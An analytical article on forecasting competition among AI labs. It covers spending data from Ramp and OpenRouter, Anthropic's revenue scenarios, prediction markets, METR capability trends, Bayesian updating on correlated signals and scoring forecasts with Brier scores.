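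The Chinese row comes from Yicai Global, which reported in September that Chinese models had led for 20 weeks in a row. Ramp's figure for those platforms is only a rough check because, as Ramp notes, they also sell access to closed models. The figure suggests that American businesses had not followed OpenRouter's developers in large numbers.

Google's lead may be noise. This measure moved by ten percentage points in a week, so two labs that are close together will often change places. Ramp's data can't confirm or rule out the lead, because it doesn't include free use of Gemini.

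### Next year's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $4.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. A forecast that assumed the same dollar increase in the third quarter as in the second would have been $18.4 billion, about 8% too high. Assuming the same revenue or the same growth rate as in the second quarter would have been much less accurate. But over a longer period, simple rules like these give very different forecasts.

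| Assumption after the third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Revenue stays at the third-quarter level | $68 billion |
| Revenue grows by 3.5% a month | about $97 billion |
| Revenue rises by $5.4 billion every quarter | $143 billion |
| Revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, 47% a quarter | about $284 billion |

The 3.5% comes from SaaStr, which inferred growth of about 3% to 4% a month in August and September by comparing the annualised revenue Anthropic reported for July with its total for the quarter. The choice between these assumptions matters far more than predicting next month's adoption to the nearest percentage point.

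Spending records can help with that choice. Ramp reported the August dip among its heaviest AI users two months before the accounts confirmed that Anthropic's growth in dollars had slowed. But a forecaster who assumed the dip would continue would soon have been wrong. Kharazian reported that the same group's spending per employee rose 9% in October, to above its July peak.

Spending by department may be a better clue to next year. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. If customer service's share keeps growing, the labs will depend less on programmers. But Kharazian expects customer service to suit cheaper, faster models, so a large rise in use there might bring in much less revenue than the rise in coding did.

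Prices also complicate forecasts. SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. A customer would have to give it about 67% more work to spend the same amount, so a revenue forecast needs an estimate of how much extra work customers have.

### The best model and the next capabilities

Usage signals are of little help in forecasting which lab will have the best model. Marshall describes a Ramp chart in which spending on OpenAI's Astra passed spending on Anthropic's Fable in September 2026. That change didn't mean that OpenAI had passed Anthropic, or even that Astra was better than Fable. Ramp figures reproduced by Willison (2026) show that in July businesses spent three and a half times as much on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. Benchmark results, outside evaluations and news of coming releases are more relevant.

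Traders on prediction markets buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Two of these markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, have offered contracts on which company will have the top AI model at the end of a month and settled them by LMArena's public ranking.

A clear rule for settling contracts makes the forecasts easy to score, but it also changes what traders are forecasting. They have to predict which models the labs will let visitors to one website try and how those visitors will vote, so the forecasts inherit the flaws of that site's ranking. A trader who had known in September that OpenAI had a stronger model almost ready, and had bet on OpenAI to lead at the end of October, could still have lost, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release.

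Forecasts of when major capabilities will arrive usually start from trends in measured ability, such as METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. For example, going from 12-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.7 doublings. That would take about 15 months if task length doubles every four months, or about seven and a half months if it doubles every two.

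The doubling time is the hard part to estimate. METR's central estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about five hours and 12 hours, imply a doubling in about two months. But the range for Opus 4.6 goes as low as 5.3 hours, which would mean hardly any progress between the two models. Better tests could narrow that range, but counting Claude's users could not. Popularity matters mostly because it brings in revenue, which a lab can use to pay for more computing power.

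### How far to move after a signal

A forecaster who has a baseline still has to decide how much a new signal should change it. Suppose someone puts the probability that Anthropic will lead on Ramp in six months at 60%. A favourable signal then appears, of a kind that appears 70% of the time when such claims are true and 50% of the time when they are false. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

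(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.42 / 0.62 ≈ 68%

Multiplying the odds by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, gives the same result. The odds rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 2.1, which is a probability of about 68%. The signal adds only eight percentage points because it appears half the time even when the claim is false.

The absence of the signal multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.5, which lowers the probability from 60% to 47%. Someone who raises the forecast for every good sign but ignores missing signs will become too confident.

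If a second favourable signal of the same kind appears and is independent of the first, multiplying the odds by 1.4 again raises the forecast to 75%. If it only repeats the first, the forecast should stay at 68%, and treating it as independent makes the forecast seven points too high. Counting ten copies of one signal as independent would push the forecast to 98%.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose that once the first signal has appeared, the second appears 90% of the time if the claim is true and 85% if it is false. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, and raises the forecast from 68% to 69%.

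Signals about AI labs often depend on one another. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reported the same lead from the same service, so the two together should change a forecast no more than one would. Spending on OpenRouter and token spending on Ramp come from different customers, but both can fall at once if Anthropic cuts its prices. Traders in prediction markets can see OpenRouter's rankings, so a forecaster who starts from the market price and then adjusts it for those rankings may be counting them twice.

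The 70% and 50% in this example are invented. Real values would have to come from a signal's record, and OpenRouter's is much too short for that, with one success, one miss so far and a few unclear cases.

### Designing a fair test

A forecaster first has to define what will count as success. Ramp's forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI within two months is specific enough to check. Kharazian's November forecast that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would quickly turn the contest into a "3-way race" is too vague, because readers could disagree about whether it had happened. SpaceXAI had 6.3% of businesses in October after gaining 2.2 points. Even if it gained that much every month, it would need about 16 months to reach OpenAI's current share.

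Definitions also need to cover small details. EconoTimes dated Google's lead on OpenRouter to 30 November, while an earlier Chinese report dated it to the 29th. The result of a bet on which company would lead on the 29th could therefore depend on the time zone used. A revenue forecast has to specify whether revenue includes the share that cloud providers keep.

The forecaster also needs saved copies of the data, because published figures change. Ramp first put July's spending among the top 1% of firms at about $7,400 per employee and raised it to $7,976 a month later. By early November, SaaStr was quoting $9,873. A forecast that July's figure would exceed $9,000 would be wrong by the first two figures and right by the third. One solution is to score every forecast twice, against the first published figure and against the figure available three months later.

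Forecasters can look up the values economic series had on earlier dates in ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's companion database to FRED. Ramp's series only recently joined FRED, so ALFRED may not have every older version, and forecasters should save their own copies.

To test a signal, a forecaster could record a baseline forecast of each lab's next share on Ramp on the first day of each month, along with a second forecast that adjusts the baseline for one signal, such as the change in OpenRouter spending. The size of the adjustment stays the same for a year. When Ramp publishes, the forecaster records both errors, even in months when the signal did badly. Revenue forecasts take longer to check because they require Anthropic's quarterly reports and, eventually, OpenAI's.

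Testing more signals also raises the chance that one wins by luck. A useless signal has a one in 32 chance of beating an equally good baseline five months in a row. If an analyst tries 20 independent useless signals, the chance that at least one does so is 47%. The analyst should therefore name the signal before the test begins, or test the winner again on new months.

It takes many forecasts to show that a weak signal improves accuracy. Forecasters often score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If claims like the one in the example are true 60% of the time, someone who always answers 60% will score 0.240 on average, and someone who also uses the signal correctly will score 0.230. It would take about 390 independent forecasts for that gain to reach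 twice its standard error, or more than 30 years at one a month. For a signal that appeared 90% of the time when the claim was true and 10% of the time when it was false, about 11 forecasts would be enough.
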